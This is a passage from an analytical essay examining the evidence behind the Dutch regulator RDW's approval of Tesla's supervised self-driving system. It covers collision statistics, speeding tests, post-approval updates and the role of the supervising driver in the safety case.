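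| Other roads | 3 in 7.0 million km | 109 in 152.9 million km | 5.0 |

If the system made no difference, a result as good as the one on motorways would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time, so the motorway figures support Tesla's case. On other roads, three or fewer collisions would occur by chance about 27 per cent of the time, so that result is little evidence of an improvement. The exemption matters most on these city streets and country roads, because the rules already allow hands-off assistance on motorways. Tesla claims that motorway collisions were 3.4 times less frequent with the system, but doesn't explain how it derived a ratio from zero collisions. Dividing the expected 3.45 collisions by one instead of zero would give about the same number.

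Chance is only one possible source of error. Drivers may switch the system on in easier traffic, and the totals depend on how Tesla counts a collision that follows a takeover. But the comparison cars are also Teslas, which removes differences in equipment between brands.

The test data that RDW used before approval cannot have established the collision rate by themselves. At the rates in the table, cars without the system would have between 0.4 and 1.3 collisions in 1.8 million kilometres. Even if all 1,000 test runs had gone perfectly, they would only show that fewer than about three in 1,000 comparable runs fail. RDW may have had other useful measurements, such as hard braking or lane departures, but outsiders can't assess them without the results.

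In June, Reuters reported that independent researchers had called safety statistics Tesla supplied to European regulators misleading, according to *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to reopen the approval and denied that it rested on those statistics. RDW told Reuters that it had not relied on data from Tesla. In its own explanation, however, RDW says it used Tesla data after validating how the company collected them. Both statements could be true if RDW meant different data, but nobody outside the process can tell without publication.

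ETSC also cites American evidence. The US regulator NHTSA is investigating whether the system recognises when glare or other conditions degrade its cameras, as well as reports that it has ignored red lights. SicurAUTO.it reports that the visibility investigation covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. RDW replies that the European and American versions are not directly comparable, which is a fair reason not to apply American crash rates to Europe. But if the versions differ too much for American failures to count against the European one, American mileage is also weak evidence that the European version is safe. The investigations still identify conditions that European testers should examine.

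### Speeding and the changes after approval

Some of the objections concern design choices, not failures to generalise. The approved system at first let drivers set a speed up to 50 per cent above the limit it had recognised. SicurAUTO.it describes tests by the Belgian organisation Johanna.be in Brussels in July 2026, in which the car exceeded the 30 km/h limit on 16 of 29 stretches, at an average speed of 44 km/h. That is just under the 45 km/h that the setting allowed, so the setting may explain much of the speeding, but not why the car often displayed the wrong limit or tried to overtake cyclists in streets where cyclists have priority.

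In November, RDW approved cutting the speed margin to 10 per cent and resetting it to zero whenever the car starts (UA.News, *Tesla limits driver-assistance speeding in Europe*). A second update added earlier warnings for inattentive drivers and required hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. ETSC argues that UN Regulation 171 forbids any speed margin and that Tesla had not requested an exemption for hands-off driving above 130 km/h.

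These changes are an example of the continuous adjustment that Eriksson describes. They show that monitoring after approval can lead to improvements, but they also mean that the car on the road is no longer quite the one RDW originally assessed. RDW tested both updates and reported no adverse effects. It has also increased Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly. According to NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026), RDW stated in December that no incidents had required it to intervene.

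The absence of an intervention is a weak measure of safety. In June, RDW reported about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents", although Tesla's own count for nearly the same distance included three collisions. RDW apparently does not count every collision as a relevant incident, and it does not define the term in its explanation. The claim would be testable if RDW published a threshold, such as a collision rate at which it would suspend the approval.

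### How a supervising driver changes the argument

The manufacturer of a driverless car has to support the claim that the system handles its domain safely or reaches a safe state by itself. Tesla's system is supervised, so the claim is instead that the car and an attentive driver are safe together. Under this claim, the learned function may fail in an unfamiliar situation as long as the driver corrects it in time.

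People can recognise objects they have never seen on a road, so a driver's recognition failures overlap with a network's much less than a second network's would. An attentive driver may therefore be a better safeguard than a novelty monitor when an unfamiliar object is in clear view. In glare, darkness or fog, the driver and the cameras may both see too little, and their failures are then no longer independent.

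The rate of uncorrected errors is the rate of dangerous errors multiplied by the share that the driver fails to correct. Suppose the function makes a dangerous error every 1,000 kilometres and the driver misses one in a hundred, so that an uncorrected error occurs every 100,000 kilometres. If an update makes errors ten times rarer, but drivers relax and miss one in ten, the rate of uncorrected errors stays the same. ETSC notes that the US National Transportation Safety Board found overreliance on driver assistance had contributed to two fatal crashes.

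Tesla's system monitors whether the driver's eyes are on the road and the hands are available. This can show that a driver is looking ahead, but not that the driver has noticed the car isn't going to brake. A supervisor has to judge both the traffic and the car's likely response. At 100 km/h, the car travels 28 metres while the driver waits one second to see whether it will react. The driver also remains responsible for the system's routine mistakes. Tesla's manual, as quoted by Claims Journal (2026), warns drivers not to rely on the system alone for speed limits.

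A safety case for a supervised system needs evidence about how quickly drivers take over after weeks of uneventful driving, which of the system's errors they miss, and whether they understand what it can't do. ETSC asked RDW for such evidence, including the effect of hands-off driving on reaction times. RDW's public explanations describe the driver monitoring but do not give these measurements.

Supervised mileage is also poor evidence that the driver can later be removed safely. The collision count measures how well the car and driver perform together, and NodoZone notes that no figures are available on how often drivers had to intervene. Tesla's count of three collisions on Dutch roads outside motorways excludes any that drivers prevented, however many there were.
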